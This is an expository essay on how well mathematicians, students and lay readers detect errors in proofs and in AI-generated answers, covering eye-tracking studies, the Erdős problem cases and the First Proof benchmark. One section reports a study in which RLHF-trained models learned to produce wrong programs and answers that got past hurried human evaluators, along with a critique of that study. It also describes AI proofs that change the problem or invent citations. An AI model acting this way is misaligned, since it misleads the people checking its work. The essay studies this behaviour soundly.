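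The integral argument divided the Loughborough mathematicians evenly. The usual rule for integrating xᵏ breaks down at k = −1, because it divides by zero. The argument rewrites the rule, with a new constant c, as

∫xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c,

then lets k approach −1. The fraction approaches ln x, the natural logarithm, and the argument concludes that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c. This is correct, but the last step assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. Like the ε/3 argument, it needs uniform convergence, which does hold on any closed interval of positive numbers. Some of the mathematicians who discussed the argument worried about other things it left unsaid. One could not tell which definitions of the exponential and the logarithm it was using, and suspected that it worked anyway.

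Twelve people are too few to show how common such splits are. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus, and the mathematicians also disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and people who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when the researchers showed them a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

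If those who accepted the proof had simply overlooked a problem, pointing it out should have changed more verdicts. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. That seems the better explanation, although people can also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

Mathematicians agree more about some kinds of proof than others. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to a summary by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one. More than 98% agreed about the other three, which were two textbook-style proofs and an argument from examples alone. The mathematicians who disagreed about the computer-assisted and visual proofs knew that many colleagues would not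 share their view.

Mathematicians seem to agree about proofs that are conventional and complete, or plainly broken. They disagree more about how much an author may leave out and which methods are acceptable. Someone relying on an expert's approval should therefore ask which missing steps the expert had to fill in.

### Examples, reputation and skimming

Mathematicians do not always fill a gap in a proof by proving the missing step. Weber recorded 225 occasions when a mathematician read a claim that could be judged true or false. They accepted the claim at once without comment on 122 occasions, rejected it on 20, could not decide on 6, and accepted it only after some thought on the other 77.

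In 15 of those 77 cases the mathematician worked out a short proof, and in 33 gave an informal reason. In 19 cases examples convinced the mathematician. In seven of these, the evidence was nearly as good as a proof, because the mathematician saw from one example why the claim would hold in general. In the other twelve, the mathematician noticed a pattern, failed to find a counterexample, or, in two cases, accepted the claim after trying a single number.

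These shortcuts did no harm in Weber's experiment, because the only flawed argument among the harder ones was the one about primes, which everybody rejected. But they could have hidden the error in that argument, since a reader who tested line 5 on 5, 13 and 17 would have found nothing wrong. Each of those numbers is its own prime factor.

The mathematicians also considered who had written a proof. Six of Weber's eight said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. One assumed a strange step in a student's proof was nonsense, but would "look deeper" if a mathematician had written it.

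In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) tested whether the supposed author of an argument affects how mathematicians judge it. They gave nine mathematicians six arguments, attributed either to fellow mathematicians or to undergraduates. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the attribution, and most accepted the ones they believed a colleague had written. Nine people are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but the evidence comes from an experiment and not only from what mathematicians say they do.

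Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that mathematicians normally rely on more than proofs to decide whether a theorem is true. Mathematicians do not regard a list of examples as a proof, but good examples or a reliable source can still persuade some of them, and a proof sometimes leaves them with doubts. This is a reasonable way to decide what to believe, but Voevodsky's papers showed that mathematicians can accept a proof on its author's reputation without checking it.

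There is less agreement about skimming. Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians worked out an argument's structure before checking its lines, and several said in interviews that they read a proof for the big picture before returning to the details. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine more mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* and distinguished "zooming in" on individual steps from "zooming out" to see how the main parts fit together.

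Inglis and Alcock found no evidence in their eye-tracking data that readers skimmed a proof before reading it closely. A reader who skims should reach the last line early, but the mathematicians first looked at it after 50% of their reading time on average, and the undergraduates after 66%. One mathematician said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not match this description.

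This is good evidence that most of these readers did not skim these proofs, but the average is consistent with a minority having done so. If a third of the readers had reached the last line after 10% of their time and the rest after 70%, the average would still be 50%. The dispute continued in 2013, when Inglis and Alcock published a reply to Weber and Mejia-Ramos.

Short proofs probably can't settle whether mathematicians zoom out to preview a proof before reading it closely. A reader can see all nine lines of the primes argument at once, so a preview adds little. The case for selective reading is much stronger with research papers. Greiffenhagen cites work describing how mathematicians who want ideas for their own research look for key passages instead of reading from start to end, much as the referees in his study do. Inglis and Alcock leave open whether mathematicians zoom out when they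 read research-level work.

### What expert readers do differently

The eye-tracking results suggest that much of the skill is a habit of asking why each line follows. In the primes argument, line 5 does not follow from line 4. It is a new claim about all numbers of a certain kind, given without a reason. A reader who checks only that the symbols are consistent will see nothing wrong, but one who asks for a reason has to think about how remainders multiply, and may soon come across 3 × 3 = 9.

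This habit may be teachable. Inglis and Alcock recommend training students to explain the steps of a proof to themselves, and Hodds, Alcock and Inglis later reported that this training improves proof comprehension. Comprehension is not quite the same skill as spotting errors, but both depend on finding the reasons that the author left out.

But nobody can question every line equally hard, and experts also know which claims should be difficult. One of Weber's mathematicians hesitated over the missing step because the exercise would be "silly" if the class already had the theorem about primes dividing products, so the student had probably skipped the step that needed proving. This reasoning takes some knowledge of the subject and of what other people in it would accept without proof. Selden and Selden's students tended more to focus on whatever looked odd. Most of them spent considerable time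 deciphering a botched line of algebra in the muddled argument, although that line had no bearing on whether the argument was a proof.

Experts also remember cases where plausible claims fail. One mathematician in Weber's study described having "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" in analysis, their own field, and could use it to judge whether the flow of an argument was right. In an unfamiliar field such as number theory, they said, they would not trust their intuition and would have to check every step.

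Not all mathematicians are this careful outside their own field. Another of the eight said that, for a published proof in an unfamiliar area, "my inclination would probably be just to believe it". A mathematician who approves a proof outside their field may therefore have checked every line or hardly any.

### How far the results reach

All these readers knew they were looking for mistakes, and many of the arguments contained one, so they may have been more suspicious than referees usually are. The experiments also took place at a handful of universities. Weber's mathematicians spent no more than twenty minutes on any proof, and they might have done better with weeks.

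They also did worse when the mathematics was harder. One of Weber's advanced arguments was a correct proof about perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors. The proof was only twenty lines long, adapted from a published article and suitable for an advanced undergraduate course. All eight mathematicians had doctorates and experience as referees. Four accepted the proof, three could not decide, and one called it "probably valid" but wanted more time.

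The flaws in these arguments were also unusually easy to spot. Students had written two of the three arguments that no mathematician accepted, and the clumsy notation in the muddled one gave experts good reason to be suspicious. Only Weber's decoy about primes had a false claim among otherwise correct, neatly written lines. It comes closest to the subtle errors in AI proofs, but a reader who knew some number theory could still refute it using only the number 9.

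## How well specialists and non-specialists spot errors in AI answers

A reader who catches students' mistakes may still miss a language model's, which can lack the usual warning signs. Researchers have started to test how people with different amounts of training judge AI answers. Most of these experiments concern physics, general knowledge or programming, and few compare experts and novices on the same wrong answers.

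### Trainee teachers and a charged rod

Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, describe a class with 20 trainee physics teachers. The students first wrote down what they would look for in a classmate's solution, then spent about 75 minutes on a problem in small groups. Each student then gave the same problem to a chatbot, read its answer once and chose one of three verdicts: accept it, lean towards accepting it but check one or two points, or not accept it.

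The problem concerns a straight rod of length L with an even electric charge, λ per unit of length. The task is to find the electric field at a point a distance d from one end of the rod, measured at right angles to it. The part of the field that points directly away from the rod is

E = kλL / (d√(L² + d²)),

where k is a constant of nature. Getting there takes an integral, which adds up the contributions of all the small pieces of the rod. Eight students solved the problem at least in part. The other 12 did not reach a consistent result, mainly because of the integrals.

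None of the 20 students accepted the chatbot's answer outright. Six of the eight who had made progress on the problem leaned towards accepting it, as did ten of the other 12. The two groups reached similar verdicts for different reasons. Students who had made progress looked at signs, units and whether the procedure fitted the problem. The others mostly could not follow the mathematics, and one wrote of the integration steps, "I do not know whether they are correct".

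Suárez and González read all 20 AI answers and found them correct, so the experiment cannot measure how often readers miss errors. The students who could not follow the answers would probably have hesitated just as much over a wrong one. If so, their hesitation was reasonable but did not indicate whether the answer was right.

Someone who cannot do the integral can still test the result, and the exercise asked for two such tests. Far away from the rod, the rod looks like a single point of charge, so E should approach kλL/d². Very close to a long rod, E should approach kλ/d. The correct formula passes both tests. But consider a wrong formula, invented here for illustration:

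E = kλL / (d(L + d)).

The formula has the right units and passes both tests, but at L = d it gives 0.50 kλ/d instead of the true value of about 0.71 kλ/d. A student could find this error without calculus by replacing each half of the rod with a point charge at its middle, which gives 0.71. The hard part is thinking to try an intermediate case after the textbook checks have passed.

The students' caution may be due in large part to the set-up, since they had just struggled with the problem and had written down their criteria beforehand. Suárez and González warn that the results do not describe how students use AI on their own. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) surveyed 52 physics students before a lesson on language models. Of these students, 79% agreed that the models solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and 54% agreed that the models can accurately check a student's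 work for mistakes.

That trust is more reasonable than it used to be. Suárez and González cite Krupp and colleagues, who worried in 2023 that students accept wrong answers from ChatGPT, and Dahlkemper and colleagues, who worried the same year that good writing makes weak science look accurate, especially to readers who know little about the subject. In the 2026 class, 17 of the 20 students used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and it made no mistakes on a problem that most of them had failed to solve. *Help or Hype?* (2025) reports that most students who used ChatGPT on unfamiliar physics problems did better with it, although they had chosen to use it and may have differed from the others to begin with. In introductory physics, then, an AI answer is now much more likely to be right, but students therefore get less practice at finding errors.

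### What experts do with planted errors

When a model makes few mistakes, researchers have to plant errors to measure how many a reader misses. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI system that rates videos of teaching. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

Suppose these rates applied to proofs, and that an expert who does not object approves. The expert would then approve 90% of correct proofs and 56% of wrong ones. An objection would be stronger evidence than an approval, since it would multiply the odds that a proof is wrong by 4.4, while an approval would multiply the odds that it is right by only 1.6.

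The experts could also revise their own ratings of the videos. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI's output was correct and 21% when it contained a planted error. Mostly keeping their original ratings protected them from the AI's mistakes, but also meant they gained little when it was right.

Rating a lesson involves more personal judgement than checking algebra, so the 44% is not an estimate for mathematics. The experts also had their own opinion to compare with the AI's, which a referee reading a proof of an open problem usually lacks.

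### Length and a confident tone

People without specialist knowledge often judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people online in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or trivia, with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now far out of date, and they answered between 50% and 63% of the selected questions correctly.

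People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a participant is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. When shown the models' ordinary explanations, participants averaged about 0.59 to 0.60.

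The models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. The models therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but a reader could not get it from the explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 of the participants explanations that they had varied in stated certainty and length. Participants had the most confidence in answers that began "I am sure", less in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the least in those that began "I am not sure". They also trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (median 115 words) more than its short ones (median 34 words), but the long ones did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC for that task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a statement of about nine words that gave no reasons.

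Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also gave their own answer, which agreed with the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" came with an answer the model gave a low probability. In those cases, people were noticeably better at judging whether the answers were correct. Their own answers did not improve, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

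The experiment had no expert group, and it is only a loose guide to proofs, which often have to be long. Still, some of the AI proofs that Abouzaid and colleagues collected were detailed everywhere except at the hard step. That detail may have a similar effect to the extra 80 words on readers who cannot tell which step is hard.

### Readers with a time limit

If people approve of answers that sound good, training a model on their approval may make it better at sounding good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, usually through an automatic scorer that imitates their ratings.

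The researchers recruited 35 people to judge answers to questions about a long passage, with three minutes for each answer. They also recruited 10 students who had used Python to judge short programs, with ten minutes for each program. They used two scorers for the reading questions. The table shows the evaluators' false acceptance rates.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
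| Reading questions, scorer built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general scorer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and tested them slightly more, so they had not become lazy.

In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluators thought of. One passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. A wrong program from the untrained model passed 58.3% of the full set, but such programs typically failed the first test a person tried. The invented formula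 for the rod would get past people in the same way, because it is right in exactly the cases they usually check.

There are serious doubts about the training, though. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic scorer was not given the passage either. Under those conditions, a model can learn only to be more persuasive, not more accurate. When the critics fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

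The experiment is therefore weak evidence for its main claim, that ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence about the readers, because however the wrong outputs came about, experienced people looked at each for several minutes and still accepted between 48% and 70% of those from the trained models. A faulty training process had in effect selected errors that hurried readers would miss.

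### Price, Barreto and the Erdős problems

Outside experiments, people with little training now have chatbots attempt open problems and leave the checking to others. The best-known case involves Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, friends in their early twenties. Price has no advanced training in mathematics. Barreto is a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge and, according to the student newspaper Varsity, had solved one Erdős problem without AI by early December 2025.

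Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Price asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. He says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the result himself. Barreto has helped him find people who can.

On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of problem 333. He and Price believed it was the first proof of an unsolved Erdős problem that a language model had found entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Varsity reports that Barreto had already used an AI system called Aristotle to translate the proof into Lean, so the logic was sound, but Lean does not check whether a result is already known.

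Their next success, problem 728, presented a different difficulty. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must be larger than a fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than an amount that grows slowly with n. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) explains that the source of the problem left out two conditions, one of which limits how far a + b may exceed n. Without that limit the problem is trivial, because taking a = b = n for a large n makes both products equal to n!n!.

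Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the proof settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether this was the intended version. Other forum users worked out which version made sense, and the next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that version. This time nobody could find an earlier solution.

In April 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets (sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another). Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he used a single prompt and did not know the problem's history. Barreto saw that the answer was unusual and alerted specialists, including Jared Duker Lichtman, who had got stuck trying to prove the same conjecture. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said that an expert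 had to sift through it to understand its argument.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, used the idea to prove two conjectures from 1966 and to give a short proof of another result. A referee who judged the model's text by its presentation might well have rejected it. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that Barreto also had the solution formally checked.

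In these three cases, people other than Price and Barreto supplied the missing knowledge of the subject. Somebody knew the 1977 paper, several people could tell what Erdős must have meant, and Lichtman could recognise a good idea in a bad write-up. None of the reported problems was a false step in a proof. But these are the cases that made the news, so we can't use them to estimate how often chatbots produce false steps or how often anyone finds them.

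Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, sees the less successful submissions. He told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers written by an AI that also produced and checked the proof. He said no human has read these papers or will read them.

Even a very strong reader can raise a false alarm about a proof, and a submitter who understands the proof can answer it. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, used the same website to post progress he had made on problem 1102 without AI. Terence Tao replied that he had found a flaw. Van Doorn defended the argument, and after several messages Tao agreed that it was correct. Without that understanding, Price could only have passed such an objection on to the chatbot, and someone else would then have had to judge the reply.

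### Knowledge, habits and distrust

An expert might catch more errors than a novice for several reasons. The expert may know enough about the subject to recognize that a claim is false or that a supposedly standard argument does not exist. The expert may also have better checking habits, such as asking why each line follows, which mathematicians seemed to do in the eye-tracking study. Finally, the expert may be better at judging which answers are more likely to be wrong and doubting those more.

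Distrust alone does little, because a stricter reader rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The table below shows this effect for two readers, one with an AUC of 0.59, like the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, and one with an AUC of 0.75, close to that of the models' internal probabilities. The table assumes that each reader's confidence follows a bell curve for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the same width but a slightly lower average.

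| Reader | Wrong answers accepted if the reader accepts 90% of right ones | Wrong answers accepted if the reader accepts 50% of right ones |
|---|---|---|
| AUC 0.59 | 83% | 37% |
| AUC 0.75 | 63% | 17% |

An approval from the weaker reader multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1.08, and by only 1.34 if that reader becomes much stricter. For the better reader, becoming much stricter raises the factor from 1.4 to 2.9. Telling novices to be more sceptical of AI therefore helps little unless they also get better at telling good answers from bad.

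Distrust is more useful when it matches how likely an answer is to be wrong, and non-specialists can judge that likelihood partly from the model's wording. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants judged answers better when the wording reflected the model's actual confidence, although they had learned nothing about the subject. This depends on the model's confidence tending to be lower when it is wrong, and on its developers letting the wording show that.

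The trainee teachers are the clearest evidence that knowledge helps people spot errors. Both groups were about equally cautious and had written down sensible criteria in advance, but only those who had made some progress on the problem could apply the criteria to the mathematics. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports something similar about chatbots tested on flawed proofs in economics. The chatbots could follow a line of criticism, do the algebra and, in the best case, complete a proof once a human had supplied the key idea. But they did not decide for themselves that a result was wrong, and a person who already suspected where the problem lay had to point them to it.

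Checking habits also matter. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study ran the programs, wrote tests and looked for the places where code often breaks. These habits suit the errors that people and simpler models make, but they failed against errors that training had selected because they passed simple tests. Experts may likewise need to change their habits for AI proofs.

None of these experiments can properly separate the explanations. Suárez and González grouped students by whether they had solved the problem, which probably reflects both knowledge and working habits, and had no wrong answers to show them. Steyvers and colleagues tested only lay people. *EduPanel* reports error-detection figures only for experts, and Wen and colleagues say they did not study evaluators of varying ability.

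A better design would give the same AI proofs, some with planted subtle errors, to specialists, mathematicians from other fields and students. Some readers in each group would write down a reason for every step, and some would be told in advance what share of the proofs was wrong. If the gap between the groups in spotting errors was smaller among readers who wrote down reasons, habits would explain part of it, and if it was smaller among readers who knew the share of wrong proofs, distrust would explain part. Differences in knowledge would explain most of the remaining gap.

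It would also help to record what readers do before they judge an answer. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023) introduced CheckMate, a platform that stores people's conversations with a model about theorem proving and their ratings of its replies. Researchers could use such records to see whether an expert who rejected a proof had first asked about the faulty line or had distrusted the whole proof from the start.

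### Outside the expert's own subfield

Specialists keep some of their advantage outside their own field. None of Weber's eight mathematicians was a number theorist, yet all rejected the false argument about primes. However, that argument was easy to refute.

There is much less evidence for research-level AI proofs, because the people who organise the grading look for specialists. In *RMA* (2026), at least three experts in the relevant area judged the answers to each problem, without knowing which system had written each answer. An answer counted as correct only if every expert judged it correct. Abouzaid and colleagues likewise gave each AI solution to at least two referees from the problem's area. Neither approach shows how well a good mathematician from another area would have judged the answers.

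Specialists did not always agree. Abouzaid and colleagues had 39 solutions from four systems to ten problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* set aside one system's solutions, which leaves 29 or 30, and then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. The referees must therefore have disagreed in some way about the other 13 or 14, nearly half. Mathematicians outside the subfield are unlikely to give more dependable verdicts.

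*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) warns against treating expertise as something a person either has or lacks. It cites work by Sun and collaborators (2022) on improving chatbots, in which novices did about as well as experts on some simple sorting tasks, while experts contributed more where the task needed judgement about the subject. The same is probably true of checking proofs. A mathematician from another field can follow the algebra, try small cases and notice when a step is given without a reason. They can also ask which "standard arguments" a step relies on, but may need a specialist to tell them whether those arguments exist.

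## First Proof: AI answers graded by the authors of the questions

Measuring how often specialists miss errors in research-level AI proofs requires knowing what a correct answer looks like. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, takes its questions from research that its contributors have finished but not yet published, so graders can compare each AI answer with an existing proof.

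### The February test

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Each had come up in the research of one of the eleven authors. That author had an answer of roughly five pages or less, which had never appeared online or in a talk. The authors published the questions on 5 February 2026, posted their solutions in encrypted form, and released readable versions on 13 February. Anyone could take part, and the AI systems could search the internet.

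First Proof asked for complete arguments, which only an expert could mark, unlike the many mathematics tests that ask for a number or formula a computer can mark. The authors first tested about 20 candidate questions on AI systems and dropped any for which a system found an existing answer they had not known about.

The February test had no formal grading. The authors commented on the best answers they had obtained, which came from Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Other people's answers went to an online forum for discussion. The public models solved two of the ten questions. One of these was about an algorithm for incomplete data, and Tammy Kolda judged the best AI solution better than her own. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an older paper.

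### What Google and OpenAI submitted

Google entered Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini 3 Deep Think. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes running two versions of it without human help. Both versions answered the same six questions and gave no solution to the other four. Gemini automatically checked all twelve answers and revised two before experts assessed them. The experts accepted eight, split over one, and found the other three inadequate, flawed or based on a misreading of the question. Counting the better answer to each question, Google solved six of the ten.

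The reviewers disagreed about question 8, in symplectic geometry. Three outside specialists approved Aletheia's answer before the deadline, and Google would have reported unanimous approval if it had stopped there. But a mathematician inside Google then expressed reservations, so the team asked more people and ended up with opinions from four specialists and three mathematicians in neighbouring fields. Five of the seven accepted the proof, and two, one from each group, called it incomplete. According to Feng and colleagues, all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics and differed over how much detail a publishable proof needs.

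OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions at midnight on 14 February, just after the deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct, and Scientific American soon reported that mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. By 20 February the company had withdrawn its answer to question 2. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) credits the official First Proof commentary and further community analysis, and names no individual. The correction took six days at most, and came after the question's author, Paul Nelson, had published a solution and comments.

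That is only one proof, and it is unclear how closely OpenAI's experts had read it. Still, it suggests how much the official solution helps. People first thought the proof was probably right, but changed their minds within a week once they had the solution.

Between them, OpenAI and Google seem to have solved eight of the ten questions. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked for more detail after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts, so it is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's share was the model's own work. The forum also struggled with the volume and quality of submissions. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

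### A failed proof, followed to the wrong step

Question 7 came from Shmuel Weinberger and is about closed manifolds. A closed manifold is a finite-sized space with no edge that looks like ordinary flat space close up, such as a circle or the surface of a ball.

Unwrapping every loop in a manifold produces its universal cover. A circle of circumference 1 unwraps into an infinite line, and the points x and x + 1 on the line come from the same point on the circle. Shifting the line by a whole number therefore changes nothing on the circle. The fundamental group of a manifold consists of all the moves of the universal cover that have no effect once it is wrapped up again. For the circle, these are the whole-number shifts. Every move in the group except the one that does nothing moves every point.

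Weinberger asked whether a manifold can have a universal cover that is acyclic over the rational numbers if its fundamental group contains 2-torsion and belongs to a family of groups called uniform lattices. A group contains 2-torsion if some move in it, other than doing nothing, undoes itself when repeated. A space is acyclic over the rational numbers if a standard way of counting its holes gives zero, as it does for a single point.

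The public models tried to prove that it cannot. Their key tool was a fixed-point theorem modelled on one by Solomon Lefschetz. Lefschetz's theorem assigns a number to each continuous map from a space to itself, based on what the map does to the space's holes. If the space is compact, which for a manifold means closed in the sense above, and the number is not zero, the map leaves at least one point fixed.

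If the theorem also held for the universal cover, it would settle the question by showing that the manifold cannot exist. The cover has so few holes that the number for the self-undoing move cannot be zero, so the move would have to leave a point fixed. But moves in the fundamental group never leave a point fixed.

But the universal cover is infinite in the cases that matter, so Lefschetz's theorem does not apply to it. The models' proofs go wrong by relying on a version that would apply, stated as Theorem 4 in one attempt and Lemma 5 in another. Weinberger refuted this version with the shift from x to x + 1 on the infinite line, which has no fixed point although its Lefschetz number, as defined in those proofs, is −1.

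This shift never undoes itself, so the theorem could still hold for moves that do, which are the ones that matter. One of Aletheia's two answers to question 7 relied on an argument about those moves, and it was wrong too. It used the Euler characteristic, which for a solid's surface is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The move that sends each point of the cube's surface to the opposite point undoes itself and leaves no point fixed, so it pairs up the corners, the edges and the faces. Gluing each pair together leaves 4 − 6 + 3 = 1, half the original value.

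The halving rule works for the cube because the cube has finitely many pieces to count. An acyclic space has an Euler characteristic of 1, like a single point, and half of 1 is not a whole number, so no such move can exist on an acyclic space with finitely many pieces. For an infinite space, mathematicians have to work out the Euler characteristic from the holes, and then the rule can fail. Weinberger described an infinite space with a self-undoing move that leaves no point fixed, where the Euler characteristic stays at 1 after gluing instead of being halved.

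*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the mistake in Aletheia's answer "highly concealed". A reader who had seen the halving rule only in finite settings could easily accept it.

Weinberger could also reject the public models' proofs without finding the faulty step. The mathematician Fowler had already constructed spaces with fundamental groups of the kind in question and every property that these proofs relied on. Any impossibility proof that used only those properties would also rule out Fowler's spaces, which exist, so it must be wrong. This check requires knowing about Fowler's work, but it takes far less time than reading the proof.

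### The second round

The organisers ran the tests themselves in the next round, whose results came out in June 2026. They accepted only systems that used publicly available models, gave each system 24 hours and a single attempt, and required permission to publish every output, log and line of code. Contributors had to agree not to work for AI companies from March to September. Before testing began, they wrote down what was new in their proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find, which made it harder to decide afterwards that a question had been easy.

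The problem authors suggested specialists as referees, and 30 took part, three for each problem. Most of the grading took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each referee received modest research funding, partly from donations by AI companies. Two or three referees reported on each solution, and they knew the AI systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger.

The referees chose from four grades, and the important boundary was between minor and major revisions. A flawed proof needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would have to check the fix. Bad writing or missing citations could not lower the grade of a correct and comprehensible proof to major revisions or worse.

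The editors' final decisions were as follows.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The referees passed 17 of the 39 solutions, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, Moonshot and Momus are harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check its own work. ProofCouncil lost one answer to technical faults, which also damaged some of Momus's runs.

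The referees disagreed mostly about grades. The editors' summaries describe no case in which one referee passed a proof that another failed. This agreement is a little less impressive than it would be from referees working separately, since they met in person and could ask each other for clarification. The longest debate was over ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, which relied on a "fact" wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but could not agree whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection.

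An answer from ChatGPT cost about $12. If all 30 referees worked both days at Harvard, each solution took about a day and a half of a specialist's time to referee, and no solution could be longer than 12 pages. That estimate leaves out earlier expert work, since somebody had already solved each problem and another expert had refereed each human solution.

In October, First Proof (2026) reported on a third round with stricter marking. Wrong answers now lost points, which removes the incentive to guess, described by Kalai and colleagues. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores. A harness called MerLean solved four, and Humanize, which used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), solved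 none. Anthropic's Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five.

The chance that an approved proof is right depends on how often the system that wrote it succeeds. The reader from the first section accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. At the third round's success rates, a ProofCouncil proof approved by that reader would be 98% likely to be right, and a MerLean proof only 76%. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), both harnesses use GPT-6 Astra, so knowing the underlying model is not enough to estimate a proof's chance of being right before it is read.

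### How the proofs went wrong

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used the authors' comments from February to sort AI errors into four kinds: premise smuggling, invented citations, changed problems, and local arguments that do not fit together.

A model can change the problem it is given. In question 3, Lauren Williams asked for a random process whose long-run behaviour matches a certain formula, on the condition that the rules of the process do not use that formula. The models offered the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that can match any formula because its rules use the formula. In question 2, Nelson asked for a single function that works for every object in a large family, but in some attempts the model chose a different function for each object, which is the same error as in the false ε/3 proof.

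Mohammed Abouzaid's question 8 was about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. The best attempts from the public models smoothed it correctly near each corner and then tried to join the results. One of them wrongly assumed that the regions around the edges and corners could be kept apart. They have to overlap, because every edge ends at a corner. Abouzaid had seen at once that there must be a gap, because the attempt put each region into a standard position with no discussion of whether these choices were compatible, but finding the line where the argument failed still took a careful reading.

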